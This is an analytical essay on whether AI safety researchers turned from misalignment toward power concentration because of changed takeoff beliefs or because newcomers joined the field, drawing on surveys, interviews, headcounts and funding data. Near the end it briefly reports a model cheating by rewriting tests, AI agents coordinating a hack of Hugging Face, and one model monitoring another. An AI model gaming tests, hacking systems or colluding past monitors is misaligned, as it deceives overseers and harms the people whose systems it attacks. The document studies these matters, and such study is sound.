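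Davidson's conclusion about gradualness runs counter to the takeoff explanation. He argued that an AI takeover or a coup may be too late to stop once it is visible, so people need to prepare in advance, while a gradual loss of influence would give them time to study the problem and use powerful AI to solve it. He therefore suggested leaving most work on gradual loss of influence until later. For this reason, even someone convinced that humans could lose power gradually might keep putting misalignment first.

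### Which cases support the explanation?

The three main authors' reasons give the explanation only limited support. Kulveit's essay connects continuity with a new kind of failure, but none of the three clearly reports changing priorities because they stopped believing in a sudden jump. Christiano and Kulveit both believe in continuous progress, yet they disagree about whether alignment is enough.

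| Author | View of takeoff | Main reason behind the story | Does the case support the takeoff explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Continuous, probably lasting years | Misaligned systems could take control without a sudden jump in ability | Opposes it: the story changed but misalignment stayed at the centre |
| Critch | The danger exists at any speed | Competition can exclude humans, and technical researchers neglect this | Opposes it |
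| Kulveit | Continuous | Continuity makes other failures more likely, even with well-aligned systems | Supports a link between belief and story, but not a change of mind |
| Duvenaud | His scenario needs time to unfold | Humans could lose control even if AI obeys its operators, and few people study this | Doesn't settle it |

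## What do surveys show about takeoff beliefs and risk priorities?

The reasons four authors gave can't show what the rest of the field believed. Surveys reach more people, and in one of them researchers reported whether they had changed their minds about the classic story of a single superintelligence. But the surveys cover two populations that are easy to confuse: AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on the dangers of AI, and the much smaller group of AI safety researchers, who do. The takeoff explanation is about the safety researchers.

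### AI safety researchers in 2020

The best evidence on the smaller group comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they invited 135 prominent researchers on AI safety and governance, most of them at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 (56 per cent) replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that it had happened in each of five ways, or in some other way.

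| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans lose control once the systems are strong enough (the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*) |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future (the first part of Christiano's story) |
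| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The five named scenarios received similar estimates, with medians between 10 and 12.5 per cent. The median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. The means were higher, at 15 to 18 per cent for the named scenarios and 25 per cent for "other scenarios", because some respondents gave very high estimates.

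Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. Almost two-thirds gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios, but every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 per cent. Respondents also had low confidence in their own estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

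Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50 per cent. So AI safety researchers in 2020 still worried about misalignment, but they had spread that worry across several scenarios, only one of which has a single system taking over quickly.

These figures are probabilities, and they don't show which risks researchers would prioritize. One reader tried to infer priorities from them by matching each scenario to a field of research, and concluded that work on cooperation might be about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this. The scenarios overlap, and some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. A researcher may also think war is the most likely catastrophe and still work on misalignment because fewer people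 work on it.

The estimates also leave out how likely an AI catastrophe is. Suppose two researchers each think war would account for 20 per cent of AI catastrophes, but one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other at 50 per cent. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophic war would then be 0.2 and 10 per cent. Respondents' views on the chance of a catastrophe differed at least this much. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on a fuller version of the results that Clarke and colleagues had not published, gives a median of about 10 per cent, with answers from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

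If beliefs about takeoff strongly shaped people's views of risk, we might expect the answers to cluster, with people who expected many competing AI systems rating the superintelligence scenario low and several of the others high. In reply to a reader's question about this, Clarke posted the correlations between each pair of scenarios and found only weak ones. This is slight evidence against the idea that one underlying belief divided the researchers into groups.

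It doesn't count for much, partly because Clarke and colleagues had asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Clarke suggested that the correlations might have been stronger without this rule. Arithmetic also gets in the way. If six probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent and vary equally from person to person, the average correlation between them is

−1 / (6 − 1) = −0.2

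whatever people believe, because raising one means lowering others. A modest real tendency for two scenarios to go together could disappear into this.

According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while those on the technical side worried more about failing to solve hard optimisation problems. The blog estimated the gap from graphs at roughly 10 against 15 per cent. The composition explanation predicts this kind of pattern, but the gap is small. Policy work may also lead people to think about war, or people who already worry about war may choose policy work.

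### Why did most of them lower their estimate?

Sixty-nine per cent of respondents (about 52 people, if all 75 answered the question) said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. This is the most important result for the takeoff explanation.

Each respondent compared their present view with an earlier one of their own, so the 69 per cent figure measures change within people, which most surveys can't do. If separate surveys had found an average estimate of 50 per cent in 2014 and 20 per cent in 2020, the drop could have come from researchers changing their minds or from sceptical new ones joining. A newcomer who had always thought the scenario unlikely, and whose estimate hadn't changed, would not be among the 69 per cent.

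The measure has weaknesses. People had to remember what they once believed, and someone who now finds the scenario naive may exaggerate how firmly they used to believe it. The figure also gives only the direction of the change, so a fall from 90 to 10 per cent counts the same as a fall from 12 to 10. People's starting points differ too, since one person's first year might have been 2005 and another's 2019. And 60 of the 135 researchers whom Clarke and colleagues invited didn't reply. If none of those 60 had lowered their estimate, the share among everyone invited would still be large, at 39 per cent.

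A larger problem is what the change was about. Clarke and colleagues warn that respondents may have come to think other catastrophes were relatively more likely to happen first, without having any new doubts about fast takeoff. Suppose a researcher in 2015 put the chance of a superintelligence takeover at 5 per cent and the chance of every other AI catastrophe at 5 per cent. By 2020 the researcher has read Christiano on influence-seeking systems and Dafoe on war, and raises the second figure to 15 per cent. The superintelligence scenario's share of the total falls from

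5 / (5 + 5) = 50 per cent

to

5 / (5 + 15) = 25 per cent,

although the researcher finds it exactly as plausible as before. This could easily have happened, because almost all of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey.

The scenario also combines several claims. A respondent could have lowered their estimate of its likelihood after deciding that takeoff would be slow, that several systems would emerge at once, or that alignment was easier than it had seemed. Clarke and colleagues came to think it was a mistake to name the scenario after Bostrom's book, which describes many others.

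The 69 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that many AI safety researchers moved away from the classic story, but weak evidence that their views on takeoff were the reason. It also doesn't show whether these researchers changed what they worked on.

### What AI researchers in general expect

Surveys of AI researchers in general include questions about takeoff. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the earliest, conducted in 2012 and 2013 while Bostrom was preparing *Superintelligence*. Of the 549 people invited from four groups, 170 responded. They were told to suppose that AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that level, and a 75 per cent chance that it would do so within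 30 years.

The group that took a fast takeoff more seriously was also more worried about catastrophe. Respondents who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the two-year takeoff a median probability of 15 per cent and an existential catastrophe an average of 24 per cent. Respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors gave 5 and 8 per cent. But the two groups differed in many other ways. Bostrom and Müller had helped to organise or host the conferences, and 65 per cent of the participants replied, compared with 29 per cent of the most-cited authors. Sceptics may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire".

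AI Impacts has asked about takeoff in several larger surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, from 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares it with surveys from 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Each person got only some of the questions, to keep the survey short. The table gives median probabilities that AI will be far better than humans within 2 or 30 years of first matching or exceeding them.

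| Survey | Answers | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 213 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 282 | 10% | 60% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. AI Impacts measures time from when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher threshold than Müller and Bostrom's, which was matching a typical person at most jobs. AI Impacts also asks about AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions, whereas Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions.

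Within the AI Impacts series, though, the answers barely changed. Researchers also estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of such machines. Their median estimate was 20 per cent in all three surveys. A third question described the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 29 per cent of respondents thought it more likely right than wrong, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely.

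So the arguments published in 2018 had no visible effect on what AI researchers in general thought about takeoff. They may still have influenced AI safety researchers, who were more likely to have read them. The survey questions would also miss the kind of change that Christiano and AI Impacts argued for, because they are about the length of takeoff and don't mention sudden jumps. Someone who went from expecting a jump to expecting very steep continuous progress could give the same answers.

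The series shows that people can change their minds about when AI will arrive but not about takeoff. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median answers about the two-year takeoff did not change.

Support for safety research also grew without any change in takeoff beliefs. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 49 per cent of researchers in 2016 thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did, compared with 70 per cent in 2023. Later respondents also rated the alignment problem, as Stuart Russell describes it, as more important and more difficult than earlier respondents did. Different people answered each year, so the surveys can't show how any individual's views changed,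 but they do show that concern about misalignment can rise for reasons unrelated to takeoff.

AI researchers in general, however, did not put misalignment first in a 2023 survey. In it, 1,345 of them rated how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information came top, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people got 73 per cent, as did dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues also ranked the problems by extreme concern alone. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh in that ranking, and automation that leaves most people economically powerless, which resembles one part of gradual disempowerment, came ninth. The ratings combine how bad a problem would be with how likely it is, so some respondents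 may have put false information first only because it was already happening.

AI safety researchers are too few in these surveys to have much influence on the results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace notes that only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. Answers from AI researchers in general are therefore a poor guide to what motivated people in AI safety.

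### Interviews about intelligence explosions

Interviews can reveal reasons that questionnaires miss. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Douglas and Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

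Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to such self-improvement through incremental improvements. Academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough, and they were also more sceptical of explosive growth. So in 2025 the people who expected continuous progress were often the ones who took an explosion most seriously, almost the reverse of the 2008 debates, in which the person who expected an explosion also expected a sudden insight.

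The interviews also suggest that expecting an explosion can make people worry about humans gaining too much power, as well as about misaligned AI. Six of the researchers warned that whoever automated AI research first could get far ahead of everyone else, and one feared that the winner would gain permanent control over the future of AI. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release systems that automate AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, which would make a lead harder for outsiders to see. By contrast, one researcher who wasn't very worried explained that the change seemed "much more gradual" than people imagined. If many people reason this way, a belief in gradual progress may lead them to worry less about AI overall, rather than to focus on the dangers of a world with many powers.

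Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus, and their sample could not establish one. Only about one in seven of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk. They found some participants by searching for papers on self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. One person alone developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted some of the answers into them. The interviews are more useful for suggesting how beliefs about takeoff might relate to people's worries than for showing how common those combinations are.

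### Has anyone measured both in the same people?

No published dataset appears to record both what AI safety researchers believe about takeoff and which dangers they put first. Clarke and colleagues asked about risk scenarios but not takeoff. Müller and Bostrom, who said they would post their raw data, asked each respondent about takeoff, the overall effect of AI and their academic discipline, but not which catastrophe they feared most.

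The 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose anonymous answers are public, comes closest to showing whether takeoff beliefs and risk priorities are linked. AI Impacts assigned most sets of questions at random and independently of one another. About 300 people assessed the argument for an intelligence explosion, and 48 per cent of all respondents rated their concern about 11 problems. If the two sets came at different stages of the survey, about 145 people should have answered both. Anyone could use their answers to check whether those who found the argument convincing were more worried about AI with the wrong goals than about authoritarian rulers. Because the survey covered AI researchers in general, the result could show that the link exists among them, but not that it shaped AI safety.

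For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how much AI progress would speed up and how this would affect society. The survey links takeoff to its effects, but a sample of 18 can reveal only the strongest patterns.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public every month, so it could track changes of mind better than any single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, first reported that experts gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match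 to reality, and the institute corrected its wording. Even the corrected figure concerns how far AI will have advanced by 2030, not how long a takeoff will last.

### What a direct test needs

Testing this directly would mean asking AI safety researchers about both takeoff and their priorities. The survey would need several questions about takeoff, because its length, whether it includes a jump, and how many powers result can vary separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes gradual takeoff as continuous, observable progress that unfolds over years. This is a fair account of a common position, but it would make a bad survey question, because someone who expected smooth progress to superintelligence within six months would agree that progress is continuous but not that it takes years. Bostrom's categories, as the review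 gives them, also leave gaps. For example, a three-week takeoff falls between "minutes to days" and "months to years".

A better survey would ask researchers for the probability that AI will go from human-level to far beyond it in less than a month, a year or ten years. It would ask separately for the chance that a single advance will be worth ten years of earlier progress, and the chance that one actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The answers would still depend on the wording. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers for the year by which human-level AI had a given chance of arriving, and the other half for its chance of arriving by a given year. The first half put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second half put it 34 years away. A careful test would give each version of a question to a random half of the sample.

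Priorities need a question of their own. Researchers might divide 100 units of funding among misalignment, misuse, power concentration, war and gradual disempowerment, and then say which of these they actually work on. The test also needs the year each person began working on AI risk and the field in which they trained. Training is more useful than current job here, because people can choose a job to suit their worries. A simple version of the analysis would be

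priority for misalignment = a + b × takeoff belief + c × year of entry + d × training

The number b measures how much priorities differ between two people who joined in the same year with the same training but disagree about takeoff. It should be large if the takeoff explanation is right and close to zero if the composition explanation is right.

Even a large b would not show whether the belief or the priority came first. That would require surveying the same people repeatedly. Suppose someone's probability of a takeoff shorter than a year drops from 60 to 30 per cent between the first and second waves, and the share of funding they would give to misalignment drops from 80 to 50 per cent between the second and third. That order fits the takeoff explanation. If the funding share dropped first, the new belief may have been a justification for the change. A person's training and year of entry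 also stay the same between waves, so neither can explain a change in that person's answers.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed AI researchers in 2019 and compared the answers of 49 of them with the answers they gave in 2016. The group's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. Nobody has published a similar comparison of AI safety researchers' takeoff beliefs and priorities.

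The number of people limits what any of these studies could find. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real correlation, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. With n people, the smallest correlation that meets this standard is about

tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3))

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, changes small numbers very little.

| People | Comparable study | Smallest correlation likely to show up |
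|---|---|---|
| 18 | METR's pilot | 0.62 |
| 49 | Matched AI researchers, 2016 and 2019 | 0.39 |
| 75 | Replies to Clarke and colleagues | 0.32 |
| 135 | Everyone whom Clarke and colleagues invited | 0.24 |
| 783 | None among AI safety researchers | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in takeoff belief account for about 10 per cent of the variation in priorities. With 75 people, a weaker correlation would often go undetected, so finding no correlation would not refute the takeoff explanation.

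Unreliable answers make this worse. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, but only 60 per cent of the variation in each set of answers reflects what people really think, and the rest is noise. The correlation in the data would then be

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.3,

which is just below what 75 people could reliably reveal. Given how little confidence respondents had in their answers in 2020, noise on that scale is plausible. Asking each person several questions about takeoff and averaging the answers would reduce it, and so would surveying the same people more than once.

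## Did insiders change their minds, or did newcomers change the field?

The average opinion in a field can change even if nobody in it changes their mind, because people join and leave. Suppose that 100 AI safety researchers put the chance of a sudden takeover by one superintelligence at 40 per cent on average. Some years later, 80 of them are still in the field and average 20 per cent, while 120 newcomers average 15 per cent. The new average is

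(80 × 20 + 120 × 15) / 200 = 17 per cent,

which is 23 points lower. If the 20 people who left had started at the same average as everyone else, the 80 who stayed must have started at 40 per cent too. Their changes of mind then account for 20 of the 23 points. The newcomers, who are a little more sceptical than the people they joined, account for the other 3.

Departures can change this result. If the 20 people who left had averaged 80 per cent, the other 80 must have started at an average of 30 per cent. Losing the firmest believers would then account for 10 points, changed minds for 10 and newcomers for 3.

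The result also depends on which step comes first. The first calculation starts with the changed minds and then adds the newcomers. If we instead add the newcomers first, while the 80 are still at 40 per cent, the average falls to 25 per cent. Newcomers then account for 15 points and changed minds for only 8. Both methods are legitimate, and their results differ more as a field grows. The lower row of the table shows the same opinions with newcomers making up 90 per cent of the field.

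| Newcomers' share of the field | Total fall | Counting changed minds first | Counting newcomers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 23 points | Changed minds 20, newcomers 3 | Newcomers 15, changed minds 8 |
| 90 per cent | 24.5 points | Changed minds 20, newcomers 4.5 | Newcomers 22.5, changed minds 2 |

To choose between these methods, we would need to know what the newcomers would have believed if the insiders had not changed their minds. Someone who learned about AI risk in 2022 from a mentor who had already stopped expecting a sudden takeover may owe their scepticism to that mentor, and with a different one might have started with an estimate of 40 per cent. A political scientist who never found the scenario plausible would have arrived with the same estimate of 15 per cent whatever the insiders thought, as the composition explanation supposes.

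### How much did the field grow?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in policy, governance and advocacy grew from 100 to 500, or from 25 to 45 per cent of the field. The number of researchers who list AI governance among their interests on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300.

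The composition explanation depends on a change of this kind, but the figures probably exaggerate it. The later list is more complete than the earlier one, and it includes people whose work is mostly about other things. It counts 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. It also counts 50 at the European AI Office. The technical count, by contrast, leaves people out. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed, and that many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation.

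The lists give the year each organisation started. Excluding organisations that have closed, most people in the field work at ones that started in 2018 or later.

| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents | At organisations founded before 2018 | At organisations founded in 2018 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 604 | 90 | 514 (85 per cent) |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 489 | 114 | 375 (77 per cent) |
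| Both | 1,093 | 204 | 889 (81 per cent) |

An organisation's age is only a rough guide to when its staff entered the field. For example, an insider who moved to Anthropic, founded in 2021, appears in the last column, while a graduate Google DeepMind hired last year appears in the column before it.

Early headcounts are a better guide, though they are uncertain too. A LessWrong commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI then. The post's model gives about 50 for that year, which its author agreed was too high because the model assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. For 2016, the model gives more than 100 technical researchers, while an earlier version gave fewer than 50. If 100 people had started before 2018 and all of them stayed, they would make up 9 per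 cent of the field in 2025, and even 200 would make up only 18 per cent.

The real field therefore looks more like the lower row of the first table, where newcomers determine nearly all of the current average. How much credit insiders deserve depends on how much they shaped the newcomers' beliefs.

The field grew too late for newcomers to explain how the turn began. Technical headcount rose slowly until about 2020, and work on policy and advocacy sped up around 2023. By 2021, before most newcomers arrived, insiders had led most of the main works on multipolar and gradual failure.

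Departures may also have changed the field. The technical list marks two of the oldest groups as closed in 2024: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, and MIRI. MIRI is also on the other list, as an advocacy group with five staff. Yudkowsky kept his belief in a fast takeoff, but a poll of technical researchers would now include fewer people from his institute.

Most of the numbers needed for the calculation are still missing. We know roughly how large the newcomers' share is, and that 69 per cent of respondents to the 2020 survey had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario, but not by how much. Nobody has published the insiders' average before and after, the newcomers' average when they joined, or the views of people who left. Even with all these numbers, we would only know about belief in one scenario, and researchers can change what they work on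 without changing that belief.

### Who chooses the newcomers?

Insiders have a lot of influence over who gets into AI safety. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had the money to grow but too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. The strongest evidence for a candidate was having worked with somebody the organisation trusted. Organisations gave substantial weight to an evaluation from a known AI safety researcher but little to a professor's ordinary reference, because professors routinely praise their students highly.

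This kind of hiring favours newcomers who think like the people already there. Technical organisations also told MATS that they mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, though most expected to value people who invent new agendas more highly within two years. For policy jobs, the main shortage was of people with government experience, which people usually gain outside AI safety. It is therefore more plausible that newcomers changed the field in policy than in technical research.

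Some established researchers have looked for people with different expertise from their own. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, offered funding and expert advice to people who wanted to work on coups and extreme power concentration. It sought experts in fields including national security, democratic backsliding and competition law who were willing to consider scenarios such as AI automating AI research. A specialist in democratic backsliding who joined this way would be a newcomer with new concerns. Counting newcomers first would give the specialist all the credit, even though they would have joined because people already in the field had decided that those concerns mattered.

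Newcomers can also persuade insiders, though this is harder to document because people seldom record who persuaded them. Critch's exchanges with the social scientist Thomas Krendl Gilbert are one possible case. Another is the response to *New 80k problem profile*, in which Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, introduced her profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours. Someone who works at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, commented that the risk seemed at least as great as that of an AI takeover. They noted that AI safety had historically focused more on misalignment, and said they were "not sure if that choice has held up". They wanted ten times as many people doing useful work on power concentration by 2027, and offered money to people who wanted to move into the area. The comment shows that someone with influence over funding doubted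 the old priorities, but it doesn't show whether the profile caused that doubt.

Hadshar's acknowledgements show how hard it is to separate insiders from newcomers. She thanks Kokotajlo, Davidson, Duvenaud, Nora Ammann and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. They came to the subject through takeoff forecasts and work on misalignment and gradual disempowerment, among other routes, and some disagreed with her.

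In a third mixed route, insiders gain an audience for concerns they already held. Suppose that 10 of 100 early researchers always worried most about war and tyranny but published only one paper a year between them, because nobody would fund or read more. Ten years later, they publish 20 a year. The literature has changed a great deal, even though no insider has changed their mind and no newcomer has written anything. Dafoe, who was worried about great-power war before he joined the field, fits this route better than either main explanation. A survey of beliefs would not detect this change, so a test would also have to track what people publish.

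### Where did the money go?

Funders can bring people into a field by paying for them to retrain. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered to pay for postdoctoral posts, sabbaticals and time away from teaching for people who wanted to move into the subject. It also offered grants to projects and new organisations, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, and invited work in legal analysis, institutional economics and political philosophy.

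Two years earlier, the Future of Life Institute had offered up to $4 million through *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute, founded in 2014, said its first aim was to find out who was working on the problem. It chose 13 projects, several from outside technical AI research. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* received money to investigate how AI developers gain influence over politics and the military. Another team set out to measure how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, and two policy institutes planned to study how competition authorities should treat AI companies when national security is at stake.

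Researchers who study how AI systems interact have their own funder, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, it concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. The bulletin estimates that Macroscopic gave $30 million in 2025 and projects $100 million for 2026.

These sums are small beside what Coefficient Giving spends on technical work. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, about 40 times the maximum funding for the Future of Life Institute's programme. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the figure rose to $351 million in 2025 and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.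 It also gave more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control.

Coefficient Giving has a separate programme for governance. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, listed six subjects, including law, international governance and analysis of takeoff speeds. It gave deliberate misuse and loss of control as examples of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Power concentration was not one of the six, although applicants could have fitted it under several of them.

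A neglected subject can grow very quickly without displacing misalignment. Suppose that funders spend $2 million out of $100 million on power concentration, and later $50 million out of $1 billion. Spending on the subject would have grown 25-fold, but its share would have risen only from 2 to 5 per cent. Its share of the field's workforce also seems small. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer still who did so full-time. If a few dozen meant 36, they would be about 3 per cent of the field in 2025. 80,000 Hours also continued to rank a takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem, and advised most people to keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly.

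So far, what people write and talk about has changed more than what most of them do. Both main explanations can fit this, since either insiders who changed their minds or newcomers could produce new arguments before many jobs changed.

### Could something else have caused the turn?

One possible cause is the spread of language models. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many competing companies have sold similar systems. This looks much more like Critch's production web than like a lone program in a laboratory. Anyone who watched this could have started to worry about competition without reading anything about takeoff.

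This can't have started the turn, because Dafoe, Christiano and Critch had all published their main stories by 2021. Language models may still have brought those stories more readers and recruits. The 2025 headcount classes five technical groups as interdisciplinary or as working on multi-agent alignment or lock-in (the danger that a bad order becomes permanent). All five started in 2022 or later, but together they employ only 23 people, or 4 per cent of technical researchers. Groups classed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, employ 122, and those under language-model safety employ 82. If competing language models changed researchers' priorities, they mostly drew people towards studying the models themselves.

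Political events in 2025 and 2026 could explain part of the interest in power concentration. Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War a "warning shot" for the risks it poses. The dispute was a real example of conflict between an AI company and a government, and may have made it easier to recruit political scientists and lawyers.

However, the concern predates the 2024 American election. The Future of Life Institute's programme was due to begin reviewing proposals that July, although Davidson and his colleagues didn't publish their paper on coups until 2025. Groups outside AI safety were interested too. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power* reports on 14 fellows whom the fund began supporting in November 2024 to study how large technology companies dominate AI. Politics also doesn't explain the rest of the turn well. Fear that leaders will abuse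 AI gives people no particular reason to write about an accidental war between machines, or about humans losing influence when nobody has seized power.

Progress on alignment could shift priorities without any change in expectations about takeoff. In the earlier calculation, p was the chance that developers could steer a superintelligence and h was the value of the future if they could. With p at 20 per cent and h at 50 per cent, raising p by a percentage point adds two and a half times as much value as raising h by a point. If p rises to 60 per cent, raising h adds more. If this explanation is right, the people who turn to human power will be those who have become more hopeful about alignment.

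*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, fits that prediction. It argues that current models show "bounded misalignment". A model told to fix a program might cheat by rewriting the tests, but it would not pretend to fix the program while pursuing an unrelated plan. If so, one model can monitor another with little risk that the two will conspire. The author therefore thinks a takeover by scheming AI is less likely than before, and is particularly concerned about concentration of power. They do not consider alignment solved, and warn that misalignment could grow once AI does AI research.

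The same author finds the scenario in *AI 2027* more realistic than Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story, partly because it depends less on a sudden jump. Someone who expects continuous progress and has also become hopeful about alignment might shift their attention to human power for either reason. Optimism about alignment isn't shared across the field, though. The largest funder is spending more on alignment than ever, and when it announced this, it mentioned an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Optimism also can't explain Christiano's 2019 story, which was about what would happen if alignment failed.

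Finally, funders and researchers may have been looking for neglected work. As a field grows, the thousandth person working on misalignment may add less than the tenth person working on power concentration, so some people will move even if their view of the dangers stays the same. If this explanation is right, people who moved should give neglect as a reason, and many do. Critch gave it for his multipolar stories and Duvenaud for his work on gradual disempowerment, and Longview and 80,000 Hours give it for power concentration.

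The search for neglected work fits the recent expansion well, but the ideas were in print before the money arrived. Dafoe's agenda appeared six years before the Future of Life Institute's programme and eight years before Longview's. Neglect also can't explain the timing of the rise in attention, because the subject had been neglected all along. To act when they did, funders needed more money, a reason to think the danger was close, or both. Coefficient Giving says it sped up its AI work because transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected, and because it wants the field to be ready for a wave of new donations.

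### Did fear of concentrated power rise as fast takeoff returned?

If the simple takeoff explanation were right, researchers would have taken up neglected dangers as they stopped expecting a fast takeoff. Stories of multipolar failure and gradual loss of control roughly fit this timing, since they spread after 2018, as published arguments moved towards continuous progress. Interest in power concentration doesn't fit, because it rose from about 2024, and most clearly in 2025 and 2026, when Davidson, Kokotajlo and others were again predicting takeoffs lasting a year or a few years.

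The people involved also connect the two subjects. When Filan introduced Davidson in August 2025, he said Davidson had worked on takeoff speeds and "more recently" on coups. Forethought wanted collaborators who would take automated AI research seriously. Longview told applicants not to plan only for AI at its mid-2026 level, and said progress much faster than the current trend was plausible. It also thought hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme power concentration could come within five years. That forecast is about when powerful AI will arrive, not how long takeoff will last, so some of the new interest may come from shorter timelines.

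Defenders of the takeoff explanation would give up its original prediction if they replied that fast takeoff raises fear of whoever wins, human or AI. Something other than takeoff beliefs would then have to determine which of the two researchers study.

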